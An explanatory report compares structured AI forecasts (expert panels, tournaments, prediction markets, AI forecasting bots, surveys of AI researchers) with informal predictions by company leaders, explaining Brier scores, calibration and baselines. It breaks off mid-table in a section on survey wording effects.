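# Do structured forecasting processes predict AI progress better than informal judgment?

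## What is being compared and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasts predict when artificial intelligence systems will reach particular abilities, how widely people will use them, and how they will affect science, work and safety. Researchers make these forecasts by surveying experts, running tournaments in which forecasters compete for accuracy, and fitting curves to past progress. The heads of AI companies, and the people who write about them, share their own expectations in interviews and essays. These forecasts often disagree, sometimes by many years, and anyone who has to plan around AI must decide how much weight to give each.

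One such disagreement was over when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In January of that year Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving another, and gave a timeline of "a year or year and a half". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made in August and September by 277 experts on a standing panel. Their median (middle) forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

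Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. The announcement came 20 months after Hassabis spoke, and from a rival of DeepMind. Two weeks earlier, Brown University (2026) had described its mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, DeepMind's partner on the problem, as still searching. His AI methods had so far found singularities, points where a solution becomes infinite, only in related equations.

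Hassabis in effect named the wrong company and missed his own date by about two months. Still, anyone who believed him would have been better prepared for September 2026 than anyone who relied on the panel. But the panel gave the event a 20% chance, so this outcome alone does not show that its forecast was wrong.

### Structured and informal forecasts

The panel's numbers come from a structured forecasting process, in which organizers follow a stated method, such as a panel, tournament, model or written scenario, and record the questions and answers in advance. Hassabis's remark is informal judgment, a prediction made in a speech, interview, post or essay without a stated method or a rule for deciding whether it came true.

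The difference between structured forecasting and informal judgment is one of degree. A chief executive may take a date from a published trend model, and a survey may collect gut feelings. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd published an essay with numerical estimates of where current trends would lead by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, does not count those estimates as formal forecasts, though they had a more explicit basis than many survey answers. Todd's forecasts for the expert panel five months later were formal but, by Todd's own account, rushed. The research group Epoch AI read the written reasons in a yearly survey of 421 forecasters and found that some described their answers as naive guesses.

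Structured forecasts also draw on informal judgment. Many of the panelists who gave AI high odds on the Millennium problems cited Hassabis's remark as evidence. Dan Mayland is a superforecaster, someone whom tournament organizers picked out for high accuracy on earlier questions, mostly geopolitical ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he calls the remark the biggest single influence on his answer, which was 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

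*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that adds structure to forecasting. Everyone answers the same questions, sees the rules for settling them beforehand, writes down reasons, and can win prizes for accuracy. Many earlier surveys of AI researchers paid people the same amount however well they forecast. The median expert on the panel spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions.

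### Resolution

Resolution means deciding a question's outcome by a rule that the organizers fixed in advance. That rule can determine a forecast's score by itself. The panel's Millennium question, for example, depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute's procedure for awarding the prize. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland noticed the two-year wait and put his forecast for 2027 at 2%, since somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025.

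As a result, a proof from September 2026 cannot make the 2027 question resolve "yes". The panel's 10% forecast will look excellent on that question, even though AI had solved the problem by then. The 2030 question may well resolve "yes", in which case the panel's 20% forecast will look poor. One complication is that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

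Other sites have questions about nearly the same event, but with different rules. A question on the forecasting platform Metaculus (2024) requires an AI system that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal; its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* counts only a solution from DeepMind's team, so OpenAI's proof doesn't count. Traders there at one point gave it a 22% chance. These figures are answers to different questions, so they shouldn't be compared as rival forecasts of "AI solves a Millennium problem."

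Even carefully worded questions can be misread. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in school lessons because so many respondents misunderstood it.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, another gives it 20%, and it happens, they score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.49 and 0.04. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many questions would have done better by always saying 50%. ForecastBench, which ranks AI systems and people as forecasters, now uses a rescaled version. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*,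 by the forecasting company Good Judgment, explains that on this scale 100% means perfect foresight and 50% is the score for always saying 50%; the rankings stay the same.

Errors are squared so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Murphy and colleagues tie the panel's prizes to such rules for this reason. Someone giving an interview faces no such penalty for overstating their confidence and may gain a good deal from it.

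Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 20% on a hundred questions is well calibrated at that level if about twenty of the events occur. A single question can't show calibration, so the arrival of the proof doesn't by itself make the panel's 20% on the Millennium problems a mistake. Forecasts also need to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If half of all events happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely.

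Many AI forecasts are about a quantity, such as a company's revenue or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for AI systems). For these, forecasters usually give a middle value and a range, often from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For that range, calibration means that the outcome lands inside it about half the time.

### Baselines

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. To check, evaluators compare the forecast's score with that of a baseline, a simple rule that the forecast should beat. The two common baselines are predicting that nothing changes and predicting that the trend continues.

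In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, forecasters predicted the combined annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The forecasters did much better than a forecast of no change, missing by about $14 billion instead of almost $26 billion. But they did only about as well as a simple trend forecast. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, close to their median. The starting figure was also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling that gives $19.2 billion, so the choice of starting point shifts the trend baseline by about $5 billion.

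On another question in the same survey, predicting no change would have been more accurate than the forecasters' prediction. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been around 0.4% and ended at about 0.6%.

Forecasters sometimes depart from a trend on purpose. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, while the recent trend implied 6.8%. The outcome will test whether the experts' judgment improved on the trend.

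### Making a vague remark scoreable

Informal predictions need translation before anyone can score them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". A little over seven months later a researcher went through the possible meanings in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Amodei had not said whose code, or what counted as code, and the researcher's estimates vary accordingly:

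| What "the code" covers | Share written by AI after seven months | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| All professional programming | No estimate, but further off than at Anthropic | No |
| Lines that Anthropic staff merged into shared code | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, with scripts that run only once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Perhaps |
| A minority of teams at Anthropic | About 90% | Yes |

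Amodei's forecast also gave no probability. The researcher took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance within six. That forecast scores 0.42 on the merged-lines reading, worse than a 50% forecast would, and 0.12 on the most generous reading. The two scores differ only because of how the claim is interpreted, not because of any difference in Amodei's foresight. The merged-lines reading seems the fairest because it is closest to what programmers mean by the code they write, but somebody still chose it after the event.

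By January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding tool put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). Todd proposes a correction based on past forecasts by company leaders, in which things they said would take six months took between six and 18. Amodei's 90% forecast fits this pattern. But a correction derived from past forecasts proves little by fitting them, and it would have to hold for new ones.

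Some informal predictions have no date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". The nearest panel question, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concerns three companies of at most five employees, each worth $10 billion or more. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2032. Both forecasts could easily be right, since they concern different outcomes and Altman's has no deadline.

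### Four difficulties

People remember informal predictions selectively. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) largely conceded Amodei's remark, which its author had marked on a calendar a year ahead, expecting to find it laughable. In the week Amodei made that remark, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, predicted that AI would write 20 to 30% of code (Fortune, 2025). A fair record of informal judgment would also include Krishna's prediction and those of executives who said nothing striking. Successful predictions resurface as readily as failed ones. Todd now credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with foreseeing the wave of AI mathematics in 2026, a forecast that the critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy". Murphy and colleagues list leaders' remarks beside their panel's medians, but they warn that the two are not directly comparable, and they chose the remarks themselves.

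Forecasters also grade their own predictions. Amodei told an interviewer that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, narrowed it to many teams. The Redwood researcher who marked it wrong had expected it to fail. Todd's scorecard is a fairly harsh self-assessment that rates a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 as "woefully off". People who run structured forecasts also help evaluate them. The organizers of a 2022 tournament on existential risk report its results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and Epoch AI wrote its analysis with the groups behind the survey. Rules fixed in advance reduce a grader's discretion but don't eliminate it. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI raised the best score on a test of computer use from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%,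 so the revision doubled its error.

Ten questions about AI progress may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Epoch AI observes that scores on different benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. If so, a forecaster who underrates that level will be wrong about all of them at once, so the misses are not separate pieces of evidence. Roughly, n results with an average pairwise correlation of r carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten questions are therefore equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones if the correlation is 0.3, and 2.2 if it is 0.4, though these correlations are only illustrative.

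The last difficulty, and perhaps the hardest to correct for, is that scores depend on the period in which forecasts are tested. In early 2025, Todd recalls, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, and progress continued at the faster rate. When progress is fast, people who expect the most progress tend to score best, whether or not they have better judgment, and a slowdown would have favored skeptics. But in the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored no better. A comparison therefore needs questions on which bold forecasts can score badly, such as the survey's question about public concern, where the forecasters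 who gave the highest numbers did worst.

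## Experiments on structured forecasting in other fields

### Experts and simple rules

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. He collected checkable predictions from a growing number of experts, recorded which came true, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The economist Tim Harford wrote in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that the specialists were barely better than "dart-throwing chimps".

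*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, describes how professionals in 1988 put probabilities on events up to five years ahead, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid, a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev or a US war in the Persian Gulf. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many small explanations, were less prone to overconfidence than "hedgehogs", who explain politics through one big idea.

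These experts had already taken the basic step toward a structured forecast by making numerical predictions that could be checked against events. This let Tetlock measure their accuracy, but it was not enough to make them accurate.

### The Good Judgment Project

To improve forecasts, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, sponsored a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others entered as the Good Judgment Project and won in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of experiments they ran within their own entry during those two years. The paper is a team's account of its own methods, but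 all five groups were scored the same way.

The project asked volunteers 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 of them to nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of training and three ways of working.

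Probability training taught some volunteers to look for a reference class (past cases of the same sort), average several estimates, extend trends and guard against overconfidence. Scenario training taught others to imagine new futures and use decision trees. Each course took about 45 minutes. The remaining volunteers got no training. Some people forecast alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25.

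Both kinds of training improved accuracy in the first year, probability training more than scenario training. Teams were more accurate than people who could only see others' forecasts, and those people were more accurate than people working alone. In the second year the researchers kept only the probability training and the comparison between teams and people working alone. They also moved the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people, into five elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

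The table shows second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures to match the scale used earlier, where always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

| Second-year group | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
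| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and both together by 28%. Superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people working alone. Training had the least consistent effect. It was significant over the second year as a whole, but in an analysis by period it showed up clearly only in the middle weeks, and trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week. The comparison probably understates the benefit of training, since some people in the "no training" groups had taken the scenario course a year earlier.

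Financial rewards for accuracy don't explain these gains, because the project paid participants a flat $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, though it also published leaderboards.

Random assignment allows a causal reading of the results for training and teams, but not for the superforecasters. The researchers picked them for past accuracy, so their lead reflects a mix of talent, good teammates and effort. Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for forecasters on ordinary teams, and answered about 50% more questions. But they were already well ahead in the first week, so frequent updating can't fully explain their lead. Luck can't fully explain it either, because winners who had merely been lucky in the first year would have slipped back toward the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers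 et al., 2015) reports that the top performers did not slip back in either of two consecutive years.

To find out where the improvement came from, Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts. On the scale used here, for yes-or-no questions:

score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The N forecasts are grouped by probability, with nₖ forecasts of probability fₖ in group k. The share of events that happened is ōₖ in group k and ō overall. The term containing fₖ is the calibration error. The subtracted term is discrimination, or how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. More discrimination lowers the score. The remaining term, ō(1 − ō), depends only on the events.

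Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives half the events an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance, and is right about both rates, has no calibration error and a discrimination of 0.09. Their Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Training, teamwork and placement on elite teams improved both calibration and discrimination, and better discrimination accounted for much of the superforecasters' lead.

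Forecasts were well calibrated on the whole, except when people said 100%. Those forecasts were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to people not updating their forecasts.

The project then combined individual forecasts with an algorithm. Its best version gave some forecasters more weight, discounted older forecasts, and "extremized" the result by pushing it away from 50%. Extremizing makes sense when people hold different evidence. If ten people each say 70% for separate reasons, their pooled evidence supports a probability above 70%. A common formula replaces the average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which turns 70% into about 84% when a = 2. Mellers and colleagues report the gains from these steps in other papers, so the percentages above cover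 only training, teams and selection.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a companion analysis of more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, found that accuracy correlated most strongly with cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, time spent on a question and frequent updating. The study did not assign participants to be open-minded or diligent, so these findings are correlational.

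No group in these experiments used informal judgment, such as a prediction made in an interview. Even the untrained people working alone gave probabilities, answered questions with fixed rules, and saw their scores on a leaderboard. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding structure to a process that is already quite structured.

### Prediction markets inside companies

The Good Judgment Project also ran prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that a contract's price serves as a probability. Several large companies have run such markets for their staff. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examined those at Google, Ford and a basic materials producer. Cowgill had helped set up Google's markets as an employee.

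Ford offers the cleanest comparison. Its experts forecast weekly sales for each of six vehicle lines, 11 days before the week began. In a prediction market, employees from marketing, engineering and design traded contracts that paid in proportion to the same sales figures, and few of them could see the official forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast with the market's forecast from just before it was issued, and found that the market's mean squared error was 25% lower. With only 78 combinations of vehicle line and week, the p-value was 0.104, so a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two were equally accurate.

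Google and the third firm had no formal expert forecasts to compare with market prices. When they set up a market, such as one on the number of Gmail users, they asked an expert to divide the possible outcomes into bands that seemed equally likely. The boundaries of those bands imply a median forecast. Prices from the first 24 hours of trading were more accurate than that forecast at both companies, though Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that an expert drawing boundaries may try less hard than one whose job is forecasting.

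The markets had biases too. At Google, traders overpriced outcomes that were good for the company. Ford's traders overpriced proposed car features, and features with mixed support among employees seemingly never won enough interest from focus groups. The biases in Google's markets and Ford's sales markets disappeared over time, as experienced traders bet against them. At Google, members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades. They leaned optimistic and earned no systematic profit, while long-serving engineers at headquarters did better. The reliability of a prediction from inside a company may therefore depend on which of these groups made it.

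The prizes were small. Google offered $10,000 a quarter, Ford offered a few gift certificates, and the third firm offered only publicity, though 57 of the 58 employees it invited still took part.

Companies did not always keep markets that forecast accurately. In a comment relayed by the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson, whose pricing rule was used in the markets at Ford and the third firm, said that whether the markets "worked" depends on what the word means, because the companies had discontinued them.

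### Grading old technology forecasts

Few researchers have run experiments on forecasts made ten or twenty years ahead, because they would have to wait that long for the answers. Instead, researchers have collected old forecasts and checked their accuracy.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, were associated with accuracy. Only method and time span had a statistically significant effect, with quantitative methods doing better than qualitative ones and shorter spans better than longer ones. The result for method favors structure, but the methods weren't assigned at random. People tend to use quantitative methods on things that already have good data, such as prices or processor speeds, and those may be easier to predict.

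Old forecasts can be hard to grade. One may predict "widespread use of" some device by some decade, and someone must decide years later what counts as widespread. Fye and colleagues recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed before they could extract anything measurable from it. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Fye's co-author Carie Mullins set out to verify at least 400 long-term forecasts and test whether method, time span or subject made a difference.

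Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the grading rule. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, graded 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020 and rated their accuracy as quite high. In a later summary for the NATO Defense College, they gave a figure of 76% or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". The grades came out two years before the target date. Alexander Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, which has a stake in the usefulness of military forecasting.

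In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. According to Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of them good and timely, with wide differences between fields. If "very likely" means at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. The military forecasts got much better grades, but that doesn't show that military forecasters are better than futurists, because the two sets of forecasts differed in difficulty and grading standards.

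Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search for evaluations of long-range forecasts, meant to help the funder decide how far to trust them. The results were disappointing. The search found only a few evaluations, including Fye's and Kott's, which shared many of the same limitations, and grading more old forecasts seemed like more work than the results would be worth. Most old forecasts don't include probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score, and without a baseline, a 76% success rate might reflect either skill or easy questions.

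### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and their process is about as structured as a forecaster's can be, because it is a program. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025), a paper by the developers of one such system, reported that the system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. By July 2026 several systems had reached that level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench.

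The leading system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters the results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Harford reports that, as of the autumn, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A score S on that index corresponds to a Brier score of (1 − S/100)², which is about 0.097 for both superforecasters and the best AI systems, and about 0.138 for ordinary people.

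"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because it means only that the institute's test could not rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison also relies on forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024 about different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

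Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim on this ground and others. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had shown that teamwork helps. ForecastBench also takes some questions from prediction markets and shows AI systems the market price, which they can copy. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

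*The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, tests how much anyone adds to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none demonstrably beat it once the analysis corrected for multiple testing. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. These results equally weaken the claims that AI and superforecasters have shown independent judgment on market questions.

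Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems, because people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions in the same season. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the setup in early 2026. Ten Metaculus "Pros", chosen for their record, had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using questions that the Pros had not answered, so that a bot couldn't be selected because of lucky guesses on the questions used to compare bots with Pros.

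The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1 means about 1% less. The bot team scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025, and −1.25 in spring 2026. For the summer 2026 contest, Wilson (2026) reports a score of −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, in Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Pros were ahead in every season, but their summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck.

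Good Judgment had asked for fresh human forecasts from people who could talk to each other. When Metaculus supplied them, the bots still did about as well as the humans. Good Judgment's article cites earlier seasons, in which Pros won by a large margin, but the two 2026 results supersede that evidence. Individually, four of the ten Pros still finished the summer ahead of every bot.

Selection mattered among the bots, as it did in the human tournaments. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the Pros, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. In a separate Metaculus competition that summer, AI systems held five of the top ten places on August 20, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of these systems, had written that they couldn't compete with the best people.

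### Why the results may not carry over to AI progress

Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from short-range forecasts. Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. The Metaculus questions closed within a season, and Ford's traders forecast less than three weeks ahead. Many forecasts of AI progress, however, run to 2030 or 2040. *How feasible is long range forecasting* compares superforecasters' accuracy about 125 and about 375 days before questions closed, and suggests that accuracy might decline "fairly slowly" over longer spans, but acknowledges that we can't know. Tetlock's experts, who forecast up to five years ahead, are a discouraging precedent, though they lacked the Good Judgment Project's training and teams.

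Participants in the Good Judgment Project also got quick feedback, since they saw their scores as questions closed. Mellers and colleagues compare them with weather forecasters and bridge players, who are well calibrated because they learn immediately whether they were right. This feedback also let the researchers pick out the top 2% of participants after a year and 85 questions. Organizers can't select forecasters for questions about AI in 2035 this way. They can use short-range AI questions instead, but those outcomes tend to move together, so a single year of them is a weak test of skill.

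The probability course also taught people to start from base rates, or how often similar things had happened, which works when the past is a fair sample of the future. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring Metaculus contest resolved "no", and the standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". By January 2025, one Millennium Prize Problem had been solved in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution within 20 months was under 7%, but an AI company had one by September 2026.

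Base rates can fail in geopolitics too. In 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near the historical rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on that question (0.72 on the halved scale) than untrained people working alone (0.66). One such miss hardly affects an average over 199 questions, because most of the others follow past patterns. A set of AI questions in a period of rapid change might contain many such misses, all in the same direction.

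Sharing information, pooling forecasts and updating them frequently depend less than reference classes do on the future resembling the past, so their benefits seem the most likely to carry over to AI. The benefit of choosing forecasters by their geopolitical record seems less likely to carry over. In Todd's scorecard of AI forecasts, superforecasters had larger errors than AI experts.

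## Surveys of AI researchers

Survey organizers have asked AI researchers to predict when AI will reach major milestones since at least 2009, on the reasonable assumption that the people who build the technology know the most about it. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The largest effort since then is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with Katja Grace leading each wave.

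The survey is structured in that its organizers write definitions, repeat nearly identical questions and publish the answers. It otherwise has little in common with the Good Judgment Project, because respondents answer alone and only once, and they receive no scores.

### Who answers

In 2016 and 2022 the organizers invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. For 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 authors with working email addresses replied, a response rate of 15%. The rate was 17% in 2022 and, according to Scott Alexander's Asterisk essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, 21% in 2016.

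A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of forecasting methods, expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. The organizers tried to prevent this by describing the topic in their invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also paid $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, after a pilot in which people offered money responded much more often.

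Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years sooner than other respondents. The lower response rate in Asia therefore probably made the survey's dates a little too late, which is the opposite of the bias the review warns about.

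Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. The organizers find this reassuring because it means people with a cause did not dominate the survey. It also means most answers came from people who had never studied the question and spent a few minutes on it. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", but defends them as better than the unstated guesses policy would otherwise rest on.

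### From three answers to one date

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, along with four occupations and two versions of general human-level performance. Each respondent who got the task questions saw four of them, and each task received about 250 estimates. The organizers called a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to.

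The organizers randomly split respondents into two groups. For each milestone, one group estimates the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other estimates the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early wave that the organizers kept for consistency.

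In 2023, about 200 of 2,752 respondents said an event was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one. That is impossible, and the organizers excluded those answers.

They then turned each triple into a smooth curve, so that they could read off a probability for any year. They used the gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has two adjustable parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the milestone is feasible within t years is

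F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k)θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each respondent the organizers chose the k and θ that minimize Σ(pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², the squared gaps between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve.

In 2023, respondents who named years gave median estimates of 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A gamma curve with k = 1.3 and θ = 20 comes close, giving 12%, 51% and 87% at those times. A curve with only two parameters generally can't match all three points exactly.

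The organizers pool the curves by averaging them year by year. If N people have curves F₁ to F_N, the pooled probability at time t is (1/N) Σ Fⱼ(t), and the published date is the year in which this average crosses 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not work because some people answered "never", which the organizers entered as 100,000,000 years, and a few such answers would dominate the average.

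Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 analysis to see how much these choices matter. The gamma curve fits some people badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors mostly cancel out when the responses are pooled. Replacing the gamma with Adamczewski's own proprietary curves, which pass through all three points, hardly changed the pooled result.

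The choice between the mean and the median of the curves matters more. If three people give a milestone a 1%, 5% and 60% chance of being reached by some year, the mean is 22% and the median is 5%. A few people who expect fast progress can therefore pull the mean curve up in the early years, and a few who expect very slow progress, or none, can hold it down later. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. The published dates therefore depend on a choice that nobody has a strong argument for.

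### Wording effects

The organizers ask about general human-level performance in two ways. The HLMI question covers every task, and the question on full automation of labor covers every occupation. In both, machines must do the work better and more cheaply than people, and the organizers tell respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so forecasts for the two should give similar dates.

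| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance: all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance: all occupations |
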